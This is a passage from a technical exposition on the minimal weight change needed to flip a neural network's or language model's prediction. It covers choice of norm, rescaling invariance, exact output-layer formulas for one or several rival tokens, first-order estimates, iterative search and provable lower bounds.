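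L∞ suits rounding to evenly spaced values because such rounding moves each weight by at most half a step. If half a step is less than the L∞ flip distance, rounding cannot change the answer. In the two-weight model, the prompt (3, 4) has an L∞ flip distance of 1/7, or about 0.14. Rounding to multiples of 0.25 moves each weight by at most 0.125, so the answer cannot change. Rounding to multiples of 0.5 could move a weight by 0.25, so there is no guarantee that the answer stays the same. The actual weights, 1 and −0.5, are already multiples of 0.5, so they would not move. The L∞ distance describes the worst case, in which every rounding error moves the model toward a different answer, and there is no reason to expect that of real rounding errors.

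Minimizing the L1 norm favors changes to a few weights. Goldberger and colleagues removed the same watermark twice from an output layer with 1,500 weights, minimizing the L∞ norm in one case and the L1 norm in the other. The L∞ solution changed almost all the weights by 0.32, while the L1 solution changed one weight by 35.3. Each solution is the smallest possible in its own norm. Across the 100 watermarks, the L∞ changes reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 97% to between 86% and 88%. The L1 changes reduced it to 94% on average, but to 56% in the worst case.

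As the change of 35.3 shows, a small number of changed weights is not the same as a small L1 norm. Someone who cares only about how many weights change should count them directly. *Tree-Ising* (2026) takes a similar approach to repairing language models. It aims to modify as few weights as possible and multiplies the chosen ones by powers of two.

The L2 norm measures overall size without favouring concentrated or spread-out changes. It is a reasonable default when nobody has a particular kind of change in mind, and it gives convenient closed-form solutions such as the passive-aggressive update.

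Distances in different norms are not comparable, and L2 and L∞ distances depend heavily on the number of weights. If a margin depends equally on a million weights, the L1 flip distance is a thousand times the L2 distance and a million times the L∞ distance.

### Keeping other outputs fixed

So far the problem doesn't limit the weight change's other effects. People repairing a model usually add such limits, which can change the answer greatly. The table shows the smallest L2 change that makes yes and no tie on the prompt (3, 4), again with weights (1, −0.5), while protecting one other prompt.

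| Protected prompt | Its answer must stay yes | Its margin must stay exactly the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| (4, 5) | 0.20 | 6.40 |
| (6, 8) | Impossible beyond a tie | Impossible |

In this example, requiring another prompt to keep its answer doesn't make the smallest change any larger if that prompt's margin is wide enough. The prompt (4, 5) starts with a margin of 1.5, and the unrestricted change reduces it to 0.22, which is still a yes. Keeping that margin at exactly 1.5 requires a change 32 times as large, because the encodings (3, 4) and (4, 5) point in almost the same direction. The encoding (6, 8) points in exactly the same direction as (3, 4), so no weight change can give those two prompts different answers.

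The unrestricted distance measures how easily an answer can change by any means, including damage to the whole model. The restricted distance measures how easily it can change without disturbing a set of protected outputs, so it depends on which outputs are chosen. A large restricted distance may mean that the answer is robust, or only that the model computes a protected answer in nearly the same way. A study that protects other outputs should therefore report the unrestricted distance as well, to help distinguish these cases. The unrestricted distance is also the relevant one for questions such as whether rounding could flip an answer, because rounding can change other outputs too.

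Two recent repair methods impose both kinds of constraint on language models. *WARP* (2026) seeks a minimal change to one layer of a transformer that classifies text. It requires positive margins on the inputs under repair and preserves the model's predictions on a set of other inputs. It treats the effect of the weight change as linear, which turns the problem into a quadratic program, and then checks each repaired input. *FORGE* (2026) adapts this to the output layer of a model that generates text. Each unwanted token must fall below a chosen reference token by a set margin, and at protected positions the top token must keep a set lead over the other candidates. The program has several hundred constraints, and the solver either finds a change that meets them all or reports that none exists. It considers only changes built from a limited set of directions, so when it finds none, a solution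 may still exist elsewhere in the output layer.

Many repair methods don't explicitly protect the model's other outputs and instead rely on a small change doing little harm. The evidence that it does little harm is mixed. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's tests on photographs, the smallest change to the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points, compared with 8.2 to 15.4 for ordinary retraining on the same examples. But the smallest change to an earlier layer could lower accuracy much more. In one of Goldberger and colleagues' trials, the smallest L1 change that removed five chosen watermarks also removed 75 others. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) therefore treats restored outputs, unrelated outputs and distance from the original weights separately.

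### The rescaling objection

A serious difficulty remains even after all these choices, because two models that give the same output on every input can have different distances. Consider a model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, whose margin on input $x$ is $u \cdot v \cdot x$. The margin is $x$ with weights (1, 1), (10, 0.1) or (1000, 0.001). To bring it to zero, at least one of the weights must become zero. The smallest change that does this is 1 for the first pair, 0.1 for the second and 0.001 for the third, whether we use the L1, L2 or L∞ norm.

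Large networks allow the same rescaling. Many use units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's outputs the same. Two networks can therefore compute the same function but have different flip distances.

For some purposes, the distance should differ between two models that behave identically. Rounding the weights to multiples of 0.25 leaves (1, 1) unchanged but turns (10, 0.1) into (10, 0), which destroys the prediction. The second version is more fragile under rounding, as its smaller distance indicates. The objection is stronger against reading the distance as the strength of a belief or the security of a piece of knowledge, because two models that behave identically would then count as holding the same belief with different strength.

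The natural fix is to measure each change relative to the weight's size. Setting a weight of 1 to zero and setting a weight of 0.1 to zero are both changes of 100%, so the two versions have the same relative distance. This holds for any rescaling of single units, because multiplying a weight by 0.9 has the same effect on the output before and after rescaling. Relative size is also the right measure for the floating-point formats that store most language models, because the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. In the 16-bit format BF16, rounding changes a normal weight by at most about 0.4% of its size.

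Relative measurement also has problems, because no percentage change can move a weight away from zero, although further training can. With weights (1, 0) and the prompt (1, 5), the ordinary flip distance is about 0.2, and nearly all of that change is in the second weight. The relative measure holds that weight at zero and gives a distance of 1, so it misses how easily a small change to the second weight flips the prediction.

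The relative measure also depends on how a model distributes its computation across units. Suppose the margin on input $x$ is $(u_1v_1 + u_2v_2)\,x$. The margin equals $x$ for the weights $u = (1, 1)$, $v = (0.5, 0.5)$, which use both units equally, and also for $u = (\sqrt2, 0)$, $v = (1/\sqrt2, 0)$, which use only one.

| Stored weights | L2 distance to a zero margin | Relative L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
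| Work shared between two units | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Work done by one unit | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Here only the ordinary distance, not the relative one, is the same for both versions. The same freedom exists in a transformer's attention layers, which apply certain pairs of matrices one after the other with no activation function in between.

A compromise is to divide the change to each layer by the L2 norm of that layer's weights. This lets zero weights move, and it gives the same result for the table's two versions and after whole layers are rescaled. But rescaling a single unit can still change the result. The result also depends on weights that have nothing to do with the prompt, since large weights elsewhere in a layer make any change to the layer look small.

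Comparisons between layers are therefore unreliable. In the version with weights (10, 0.1), the distance is 10 if only $u$ can change and 0.1 if only $v$ can, which might suggest that the prediction is 100 times as sensitive to changes in $v$'s layer as in $u$'s. In the version with weights (1, 1), the two distances are equal. Comparisons between separately trained models have the same problem, and they usually also involve different numbers of weights.

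Comparing two prompts in one model is safer, provided that the free weights, the norm and $\gamma$ stay the same, but the result still depends on the stored weights. Suppose one prompt relies on a unit with weights (1, 1), another relies on a unit with weights (0.5, 2), and only these four weights may change. The first prompt's distance is 1 and the second's is 0.5. Rescaling the first unit to (10, 0.1) changes no output, but it reduces the first prompt's distance to 0.1 and so reverses the order. If only the output layer may change, multiplying every hidden state by the same factor and dividing the output weights by it scales all the distances equally, so the order of the prompts stays the same.

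## Solving the problem exactly for the output layer

When only the output matrix may change, we can solve exactly for the smallest weight change that alters the prediction. The earlier layers still produce the same hidden state $h$, and each logit is a linear function of one row of the matrix, $z_j = w_j \cdot h$. The size of this change depends only on the logits, the required margin and the length of $h$.

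### One rival

Suppose the target's logit trails a single rival's by $g$ and must end up ahead by $\gamma$, so the difference between them has to change by $g+\gamma$. Any change to a row has a part parallel to $h$ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part makes the change larger without affecting the logit, so the smallest change has no perpendicular part. *Online Multiclass Classification Based on Prediction Margin for Partial Feedback* (Kaneko, Sato and Sugiyama, 2019) proves this step for a closely related learning problem.

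Each row therefore moves by some multiple of $h$. Adding $a h$ to a row raises its logit by $a\|h\|^2$ and has size $|a|\,\|h\|$, so moving a logit by an amount $d$ takes a change of size $|d|/\|h\|$ to its row. If the target's logit rises by $u$ and the rival's falls by $v$, the whole change has size $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}/\|h\|$. Since $u+v$ must equal $g+\gamma$, the size is smallest when $u$ and $v$ are equal. The solution adds a multiple of $h$ to the target's row and subtracts the same multiple from the rival's:

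$$w_t \to w_t + \tau h, \qquad w_r \to w_r - \tau h, \qquad \tau = \frac{g+\gamma}{2\|h\|^2},$$

$$\text{promotion distance} = \frac{g+\gamma}{\sqrt2\,\|h\|} .$$

Crammer and colleagues use the same update for learning with several labels, with $\gamma = 1$.

For example, a target with a quarter of its rival's probability trails by $g = 1.39$. With $\gamma = 0$ and a hidden state of norm 50, the distance is $1.39/(1.414 \times 50)$, or about 0.020. If the hidden state has 2,500 numbers, 5,000 weights change, typically by about 0.0003 each.

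In the Australian example, $h = (2, 1)$ and Sydney's logit is 1 lower than Canberra's. The solution adds (0.2, 0.1) to Sydney's row and subtracts it from Canberra's, which brings both logits to 2.5. This change has size 0.32, compared with 0.5 for the change described at the start, which lowered only Canberra's row.

In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) derive the smallest change to one layer that makes a network produce a given set of logits. For the output layer, the size of this change is the L2 norm of the logit changes divided by $\|h\|$. They also use a limit on how fast logits can change with the weights to show that displacing the top label takes a change of at least the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,\|h\|$.

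They checked the formula on one input to a five-layer network with four labels, where it gave a minimum change of 0.105 for the output layer. They then trained that layer toward the rival label while penalising large changes. The predicted label stayed the same after a change of size 0.091 but switched after one of size 0.112. Since the result is a theorem, the experiment mainly checks the arithmetic.

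The smallest weight change for one prompt also affects other prompts. On a prompt with hidden state $h'$, it moves the margin between the same two tokens by $(g+\gamma)(h \cdot h')/\|h\|^2$. If the two hidden states have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the margin moves by half of $g+\gamma$.

### Several rivals

The one-rival formula is enough to find the flip distance. When the logits of the top answer and the runner-up meet halfway, every other answer's logit is still at or below the runner-up's old logit, and so below the meeting point. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the flip distance is therefore $m/(\sqrt2\,\|h\|)$, where $m$ is the margin over the runner-up, regardless of vocabulary size. With $\|h\| = 50$, the two earlier predictions with probability 0.40 and margins of 0.025 and 1.39 have flip distances of 0.00036 and 0.020.

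An answer further down the ranking may have several rivals to overtake. Take $K$ rivals with equal logits, all ahead of the target by $g$. Raising the target's logit by $u$ leaves each rival with $g+\gamma-u$ still to fall, so the squared size of the change is

$$\frac{u^2 + K(g+\gamma-u)^2}{\|h\|^2} .$$

This is smallest when $u = \frac{K}{K+1}(g+\gamma)$, which gives

$$\text{promotion distance} = \frac{g+\gamma}{\|h\|}\sqrt{\frac{K}{K+1}} .$$

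| Number of equal rivals | Share of the gap closed by raising the target | Distance when $g = 1.39$, $\gamma = 0$, $\|h\| = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.0197 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.0227 |
| 6 | 6/7 | 0.0257 |
| 1,000 | 1,000/1,001 | 0.0278 |

Changing the target's row can raise its logit relative to every rival, while changing a rival's row can lower only that rival's logit. With many rivals, nearly all of the change therefore goes into the target's row, and the distance approaches $(g+\gamma)/\|h\|$, which is only $\sqrt2$ times the distance for one rival.

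The same limits hold when the rivals have different logits. Let $\ell_j = z_j - z_t + \gamma$ be the target's shortfall against rival $j$. If we raise only the target's row, by enough to beat the strongest rival, the target also beats all the others, so the distance is at most the largest shortfall divided by $\|h\|$. The distance is at least this upper bound divided by $\sqrt2$, because beating just the strongest rival requires that much change.

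Finding the exact distance means finding which rivals bind, meaning that their rows have to change. Kaneko and colleagues give the test. Sort the positive shortfalls from largest to smallest. The $k$-th rival binds if

$$\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_{k-1} < k\,\ell_k .$$

Dividing the left side by $k$ gives the amount by which the target would rise if only the earlier rivals mattered. The rival binds if this rise is less than its own shortfall. Once one rival fails the test, so do all the weaker ones. If $K$ rivals bind, the target's logit rises by $u = \sum \ell_j/(K+1)$, each binding rival's logit falls by $\ell_j - u$, and

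$$\text{promotion distance} = \frac{1}{\|h\|}\sqrt{\sum \ell_j^2 - \frac{\left(\sum \ell_j\right)^2}{K+1}} ,$$

where the sums cover the binding rivals.

In the Australian example with $\gamma = 0$, Melbourne has shortfalls of 2.5 against Canberra and 1.5 against Sydney. Since 2.5 is less than twice 1.5, the constraints for both rivals bind. The smallest change raises Melbourne's logit by 1.33 and lowers Canberra's by 1.17 and Sydney's by 0.17, so all three equal 1.83. Its distance is 0.796, slightly more than the 0.791 for the earlier change, which ignored Sydney and left Sydney with the highest logit.

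*Exact Passive-Aggressive Algorithm for Multiclass Classification Using Support Class* (Matsushima, Shimizu and colleagues, 2010) derives the closed-form update for several rivals. *Exact Passive-Aggressive Algorithms for Multiclass Classification Using Bandit Feedbacks* (Arora and Manwani, 2020) restates it in a form that agrees with the derivation here. Arora and Manwani's version is the one to implement, because the formula Kaneko and colleagues print has a sign error that lowers the target's score.

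The blog post *column squishing for multiclass updates* (2017) poses the same problem and includes code. In its example, three labels have scores of 0.90, 2.26 and 0.26, and the required margin is 1. To promote the first label, the code raises its score to 2.08, lowers the second score to 1.08 and leaves the third unchanged. To promote the third label, the code must lower both of the other scores to 0.81.

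### Final normalisation

The formulas leave two sources of difference between prompts, the logits and the length of $h$. In most language models the length varies little, because the last step before the output matrix is a normalisation layer. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, report that virtually all widely used language models have one. The simpler of the two common types, RMS normalisation, divides a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers by their root mean square:

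$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac1d\sum_i x_i^2}} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, the result always has length $\sqrt d$, which is 50 when $d = 2{,}500$. The other type, layer normalisation, first subtracts the average of the numbers and then gives the vector the same length.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models, Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. They took each model's log-probabilities, reversed the output matrix and the other learned steps after normalisation, and checked whether the recovered vector had the expected length. The length was several orders of magnitude closer to the expected value when they used the weights of the model that had produced the output than when they used any other model's weights. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026)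 still treats a final normalisation layer as standard.

Without such a layer, lengths can vary widely. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) measured them in small looped language models, which apply the same layers repeatedly. In a model with 44 million weights and no final normalisation, the median length over 20,480 tokens was 6, but the 99th percentile was 44 and the maximum was 259. With equal margins, the flip distance would be about seven times as large at the median length as at the 99th percentile.

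Normalisation does not make the length of $h$ exactly constant, because the model usually then multiplies each number in the normalised vector by its own learned multiplier, which is the same for every prompt. Some models also add a learned constant. If the multipliers differ, the length of $h$ depends on which numbers in the vector are large. For example, the vectors (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.4) have equal length, but multipliers of 1 and 3 turn them into (1.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 4.2), with lengths of 1.5 and 4.2. With thousands of numbers, such differences tend to average out unless a few numbers dominate.

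Published measurements suggest that the length of the final hidden state usually varies little between prompts. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports last-token lengths at the final layer of around 140 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and around 300 to 330 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Across the Qwen range, two predictions with equal margins would have flip distances within about 10% of each other. These figures are approximate and cover only two models, so occasional prompts could still have unusual lengths.

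For models like these, ranking prompts by their output-layer flip distance gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the margin between the top two tokens. Those two tokens' probabilities therefore already provide almost all of the information. In the two-weight model, the prompts differed in how quickly the margin responded to weight changes, but such differences largely disappear when only the output layer may change.

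The small differences that remain depend on how the model stores its scaling. Multiplying each column of the output matrix by the matching multiplier and then setting all the multipliers to 1 leaves the logits unchanged. But the hidden states now all have length $\sqrt d$ (if there is no added constant), and the flip distance is exactly $m/\sqrt{2d}$. The order of two prompts by flip distance can therefore change even though the model's outputs don't. In the example with multipliers of 1 and 3, equal margins give flip distances that differ by a factor of 2.8 before this change and are equal after it.

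The length of the hidden state also affects comparisons between models. A margin of 1.39 gives a flip distance of about 0.007 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.003 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen's distance is smaller because its hidden states are longer, and the same rewriting would change both numbers, so the difference does not show that Qwen's predictions are less robust.

The close match with the margin is specific to the L2 norm. If $\ell$ is the largest shortfall, the output-layer distances in the other two norms are

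$$\text{L1: } \frac{\ell}{\max_i |h_i|}, \qquad \text{L∞: } \frac{\ell}{2\sum_i |h_i|} .$$

The number of rivals does not affect the smallest change needed in L1 or L∞. In L1, the best option is to raise a single weight in the target's row, which helps against every rival. In L∞, lowering another rival's row by the same amount does not increase the norm, because only the largest individual change counts. Normalisation does not hold either denominator constant. The vectors (1, 1) and (1.4, 0.2) both have an L2 length of 1.41, but their largest entries are 1 and 1.4 and their sums are 2 and 1.6. A study of rounding, for which L∞ is the natural norm, would therefore need the hidden state as well as the margin.

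### When the output matrix is shared with the input

A language model also needs a vector, called the input embedding, for each token it takes in. Some models use one matrix for both purposes, so the row that produces Sydney's logit is also the vector that enters the first layer wherever "Sydney" appears. Sharing saves the largest fraction of memory in small models, where this matrix can hold almost a third of the weights.

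The formulas assume that $h$ stays fixed, but changing a matrix shared by the input and output layers can also change $h$. For the prompt "The capital of Australia is", changing the rows for Sydney and Canberra doesn't affect $h$, because neither word appears in the prompt. The one-rival solution therefore still makes the two answers tie. But it may not be the smallest change that does so, because the matrix also contains the rows for "capital" and "Australia", and changing those affects $h$ through the earlier layers. Some combination of the two kinds of change could be smaller, so the formula gives only an upper bound on the distance.

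If the prompt is "Which city is the capital of Australia, Sydney or Canberra?", the one-rival solution changes two of the model's inputs as well as its output weights. The resulting shift in $h$ could help or hurt the target, and the only way to find out is to run the changed model. The formula then gives only an estimate, which may be too high or too low. Multiple-choice prompts often have this problem because they list the answer labels. It can also arise partway through a longer answer that already contains one of the competing tokens.

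The formulas give exact flip distances again if the output layer has its own copy of the matrix and only that copy changes. This two-matrix model starts with the same outputs as the original. However, a change smaller than its flip distance could still alter the original model's answer, because rounding or retraining the shared matrix changes both the inputs and the output weights. A guarantee for the original model has to account for how changing the shared rows affects every layer.

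## Estimating the distance when deeper layers may change

When earlier layers may change too, the hidden state changes along with the output weights, so the logits are no longer linear in the weights. Evans and Tanner note that the smallest change spread over several layers has no closed-form solution. We can still estimate its size, search for a change that alters the prediction, or prove that no change below some size can alter it.

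### The first-order estimate

For a small weight change $\Delta$, a margin $m$ with gradient $g$ behaves almost linearly:

$$m(\theta+\Delta) \approx m + g\cdot\Delta .$$

If we treat this approximation as exact, the earlier derivation for the two-weight model applies, with the gradient in place of the input vector:

$$\text{estimated flip distance against one rival} = \frac{m}{\|g\|_2} .$$

A margin of 1.39 and a gradient of length 100 give an estimate of 0.0139. For a promotion distance, the numerator is $m+\gamma$, as before.

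This version measures both the change and the gradient in L2. The L1 and L∞ formulas given earlier for a linear margin carry over in the same way. All three follow from Hölder's inequality, which pairs each norm on the change with a norm on the gradient (L2 with L2, L∞ with L1, and L1 with L∞):

$$|g\cdot\Delta| \le \|g\|_q\,\|\Delta\|_p , \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this pairing for changes to an image, and *Bilateral Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Flatter Minima* (2024) proves it for changes to weights.

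A similar formula covers changes measured relative to the size of each weight. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), which concerns training networks to withstand weight changes, describes a norm that divides each weight's change by $|w_i|+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small constant. The matching estimate is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_i (|w_i|+\eta)^2 g_i^2}} .$$

In the earlier model with margin $u \cdot v \cdot x$, take $x=1$. The ordinary estimate is 0.71 for the weights (1, 1) and 0.10 for the equivalent weights (10, 0.1). With $\eta = 0$, the relative estimate is 0.71 for both. A positive $\eta$ also allows a weight of zero to change, although such a change counts as a large distance when $\eta$ is small.

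Estimates for separate layers are easy to combine, because the squared length of the full gradient is the sum of the squared lengths of the layers' gradients. If each of 32 layers has an estimate of 0.02 when it changes alone, the estimate for changing all of them together is $0.02/\sqrt{32}$, or about 0.0035.

### Correcting the estimate along a line

Suppose the weights move in a fixed direction, and after a distance $s$ the margin is

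$$m(s) = 1 - 2s + 0.5s^2 .$$

At the start the margin is 1 and falls at a rate of 2, so the first estimate is 0.5. But at $s=0.5$ the margin is still 0.125 and falls at a rate of 1.5. Dividing 0.125 by 1.5 gives a step of 0.083, so the second estimate is 0.583. The true crossing is at $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.586, and a third estimate matches it to five decimal places. This is Newton's method for finding where a function reaches zero.

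The first estimate was too small because the slope became gentler. If the margin were $1-2s-0.5s^2$, the slope would become steeper and the margin would reach zero at 0.449, though the first estimate would still be 0.5. If it were $1-2s+1.5s^2$, the margin would never fall below 0.33, so no change in that direction would flip the answer. All three margins have the same value and slope at the start, so a first-order estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance.

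### Searching over several rivals

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turn this correction into a search for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. The same steps work for weights:

1. Run the model on the prompt and list the likeliest rivals to its top answer.
2. For each rival, compute the margin $m$, its gradient $g$ and the estimate $m/\|g\|$.
3. Pick the rival with the smallest estimate and change the weights by $-\frac{m}{\|g\|^2}\,g$.
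4. Run the changed model. If the original answer is still on top, go back to step 2 with the new weights.
5. Once another answer is on top, measure the difference between the final weights and the original ones.

The steps tend to end at a near tie, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 to change the prediction. If this overshoots, testing smaller multiples can find a shorter change that still changes the prediction.

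On four image classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found changes that were on average 4% to 23% smaller than those from an older method that solved a series of penalised problems. Their search was also at least 30 times as fast. The older method therefore often missed the smallest change. They describe their own search as greedy and say that it might not reach the optimum either.

A more thorough search would run to completion for every rival and keep the shortest successful change. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) does this for image classifiers, counting two classes as tied once their scores differ by less than a small threshold. This takes longer, but it avoids settling on the wrong rival because of a misleading early estimate.

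When only the output layer changes, the runner-up is always the nearest rival, because every rival's margin has a gradient of the same length, $\sqrt2\,\|h\|$. Earlier layers remove this equality. If the input and output layers have separate matrices, the squared length of the gradient for top answer $a$ and rival $r$ is

$$\|g\|^2 = 2\|h\|^2 + \|J^\top(w_a - w_r)\|^2 ,$$

where $J$ contains the rates at which the hidden state changes with the earlier weights. The second term depends on the difference between the two tokens' output rows. When the rows are nearly the same, moving the hidden state raises or lowers both logits together and hardly affects the margin.

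For example, suppose the top answer is "big", the runner-up is "large" and "old" comes third, with $\|h\|=50$.

| Rival | Margin | Gradient length from earlier layers | Full gradient length | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | 0.5 | 20 | 73 | 0.0068 |
| old | 1.0 | 200 | 212 | 0.0047 |

"Old" trails by twice the runner-up's margin, but a smaller weight change is enough to make it the prediction. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) similarly finds that the class closest to a classifier's input need not be the one with the second-largest softmax score. A search that considers only the runner-up can therefore overestimate the flip distance.

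To make a chosen answer the model's prediction, each round of the search must approximate all the relevant margins and find the smallest weight change that satisfies them all. Repair methods based on linear or quadratic programs work this way.

### When the search fails

The model with margin $u \cdot v \cdot x$ also shows how a search can miss a short change. Start from the weights (1, 1) with $x=1$. The margin changes at the same rate with each weight, so the first step takes them to (0.5, 0.5), the next to (0.25, 0.25), and so on towards (0, 0). The margin approaches zero but stays positive. Multiplying the total change by 1.02 doesn't help, because both weights become slightly negative and their product is still positive. The search covers a distance of about 1.41 without flipping the answer, although moving just one weight slightly below zero flips it at a distance barely above 1.

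Starting from (1.1, 1), the same search does reach a tie, at about (0.32, 0). The change it finds has size 1.27, while the shortest change that produces a tie again has size 1.

Penalised training can also fail simply because the penalty is too strong. Evans and Tanner ran the penalised training described earlier on each layer of their five-layer network in turn. With a weak penalty, all five attempts flipped the label, but the changes were 1.3 to 3.9 times as large as their formula requires. A penalty 100 times as strong made three of the five attempts fail, and one 200 times as strong made all of them fail, even though every layer had changes that would flip the label.

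A failed search therefore doesn't show that a prediction is robust. Trying several starting points and penalty strengths makes the search less likely to miss a weight change that would work, and a study should report how many of its searches failed. Dropping the prompts where the search failed may remove the most robust predictions from the averages, or only the ones the method handles badly.

### An exact formula for one layer

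When only one layer changes, Evans and Tanner avoid approximation by working backwards from the output. Let $r$ be the layer's input vector, and let $z = Wr$ be the vector that its weight matrix $W$ produces.

They first choose the exact logits that the changed network should give. They then run the later layers in reverse to find the vector $z^*$ that would produce those logits. The weight change must turn $z$ into $z^*$, so it must satisfy $\Delta W\,r = z^*-z$. The smallest such change is

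$$\Delta W = \frac{(z^*-z)\,r^\top}{\|r\|^2}, \qquad \|\Delta W\| = \frac{\|z^*-z\|}{\|r\|} .$$

If $r$ is (3, 4) and the layer's output has to move by (0.6, 0.8), the required shift has length 1 and the weight change has size 0.2. The first four layers of Evans and Tanner's five-layer network needed changes of 0.421, 0.198, 0.151 and 0.104, compared with 0.105 for the output layer.

The later layers can be run in reverse only if they are locally invertible, meaning that some $z^*$ near $z$ produces the chosen logits. For smooth layers, this holds if small changes to $z$ can move the logits in any direction. Units that replace negative values with zero can break this condition because they give the same output for every negative input. The formula still works if all those units have positive inputs before and after the change. Evans and Tanner's test network used units that shrink negative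 values instead of replacing them with zero, so each unit is always invertible.

The formula gives the smallest weight change that produces one chosen set of logits. The flip distance is the smallest weight change over all sets of logits in which another answer leads. In their experiment, Evans and Tanner lowered the top logit and raised the second-highest by the same amount, leaving the others unchanged. This choice is best for the output layer but not always for earlier layers.

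Suppose a layer with an input of length 1 produces two numbers, and the network multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 3 to get two logits. The first logit leads by 1. Moving each logit by 0.5 to produce a tie requires shifting the layer's outputs by 0.5 and 0.167, which takes a weight change of size 0.53. Lowering the first logit by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.9 also produces a tie, but the outputs shift by only 0.1 and 0.3, which takes a weight change of size 0.32. The formula with fixed logits therefore gives an upper bound on the flip distance for an earlier layer.

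### Proving that small changes cannot flip the answer

Evans and Tanner's lower bound for the output layer is a special case of a bound that allows changes in several layers. The general version uses a Lipschitz constant $L$ such that a weight change of size $\|\Delta\|$ moves the logits by at most $L\|\Delta\|$ in the L2 norm.

As with the output layer, the logits move least when the top two meet halfway, which is a movement of $m/\sqrt2$ in the L2 norm. Any change that flips the answer must therefore satisfy

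$$L\|\Delta\| \ge \frac{m}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\Delta\| \ge \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L} .$$

A valid $L$ is hard to find. For a single layer of a network without activation functions, $L$ is the length of the layer's input multiplied by the largest factor by which the later layers can stretch a vector. If several layers change, no finite $L$ holds for all weights, because layers multiply one another's effects. $L$ must instead hold for all weights within some radius $R$ of the current weights, and the proof then shows only that changes smaller than both $R$ and the bound above leave the prediction the same.

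In the model with margin $u \cdot v$ and weights (1, 1), the gradient's length is $\sqrt2$ at the start and at most $\sqrt2+R$ within a distance $R$. Moving the weights by $R$ therefore lowers the margin by at most $R(\sqrt2+R)$. This is less than 1 for every $R$ below 0.518, so the margin cannot fall from 1 to zero within that distance.

| Result for weights (1, 1) | Size | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
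| Slope limit valid throughout the region | 0.52 | No smaller change flips the answer |
| First-order estimate | 0.71 | Neither bound |
| Moving one weight to just below zero | just over 1 | The flip distance is no larger than this |
| Iterative search from (1, 1) | approaches 1.41, no flip | Neither bound |

For large networks, Evans and Tanner estimate $L$ as the greatest rate at which the logits can change with the weights, measured at the current weights. They start with a random direction in weight space and repeatedly adjust it towards the direction that changes the logits fastest. About ten rounds were enough, each requiring roughly two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and one forward and backward pass (a run that also computes a gradient).

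The distance computed from this local rate is never larger than the smallest first-order estimate. It is not a proven lower bound on the true flip distance, because the logits may respond more strongly a short distance away. The local rate can still shorten the search over rivals. No rival's margin can have a gradient longer than $\sqrt2$ times that rate, so the search can skip any rival whose margin is too large for its estimate to be smaller than the smallest found so far.

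Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, prove a limit that does hold throughout a region. They let every weight in a layer move by up to $\varepsilon$, an L∞ limit. If only one layer before the last changes, the margin between answers $i$ and $j$ moves by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\|w_i-w_j\|_1\,\|z\|_1 \times (\text{a norm for each layer in between}) ,$$

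where $z$ is the vector entering the changed layer, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the two answers' output rows. When all layers change, they add up one such term for each layer, using enlarged activations to allow for the changes before it. Raising $\varepsilon$ until the total equals the margin gives a lower bound on the L∞ flip distance.

The product of norms can make this bound far too cautious. With ten layers in between, each with a norm of 2, the product is 1,024, and the guaranteed distance is 1,024 times smaller than it would be without those layers. The true effect reaches that product only if every layer amplifies the disturbance as much as its norm allows. The theorem also covers only plain feed-forward networks whose activation functions are non-negative, increasing and no steeper than 1.

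### The all-layer margin

Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, disturb the layers' outputs and leave the weights alone. If layer $i$ computes $f_i$, its disturbed output is

$$h_i = f_i(h_{i-1}) + \delta_i\,\|h_{i-1}\|_2 .$$

The all-layer margin of a correctly classified input is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}$ at which disturbances $\delta_i$, applied to every layer $i$ at once, make the network misclassify the input. Each disturbance also affects the layers after it.

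Multiplying $\delta_i$ by the length of the previous layer's output makes the all-layer margin closely related to the size of a weight change. A weight change $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W\,h$ to a layer's output. This has length at most $\|\Delta W\|\,\|h\|$, so a disturbance no larger than $\|\Delta W\|$ can have the same effect. Conversely, the weight change $\delta h^\top/\|h\|$ has size $\|\delta\|$ and adds $\delta\|h\|$. So if an input passes through each matrix once and disturbances are added only directly after each multiplication, the all-layer margin equals the L2 flip distance over all the matrices.

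If the disturbances come after the activation functions instead, they can produce outputs that no weight change could, such as a negative value from a unit whose output is never negative. For activation functions no steeper than 1, the all-layer margin is then a lower bound on the flip distance. The equality also fails for transformers, because they apply the same matrix at every position in the prompt, so independent disturbances at two positions may not correspond to any single weight change of the same size.

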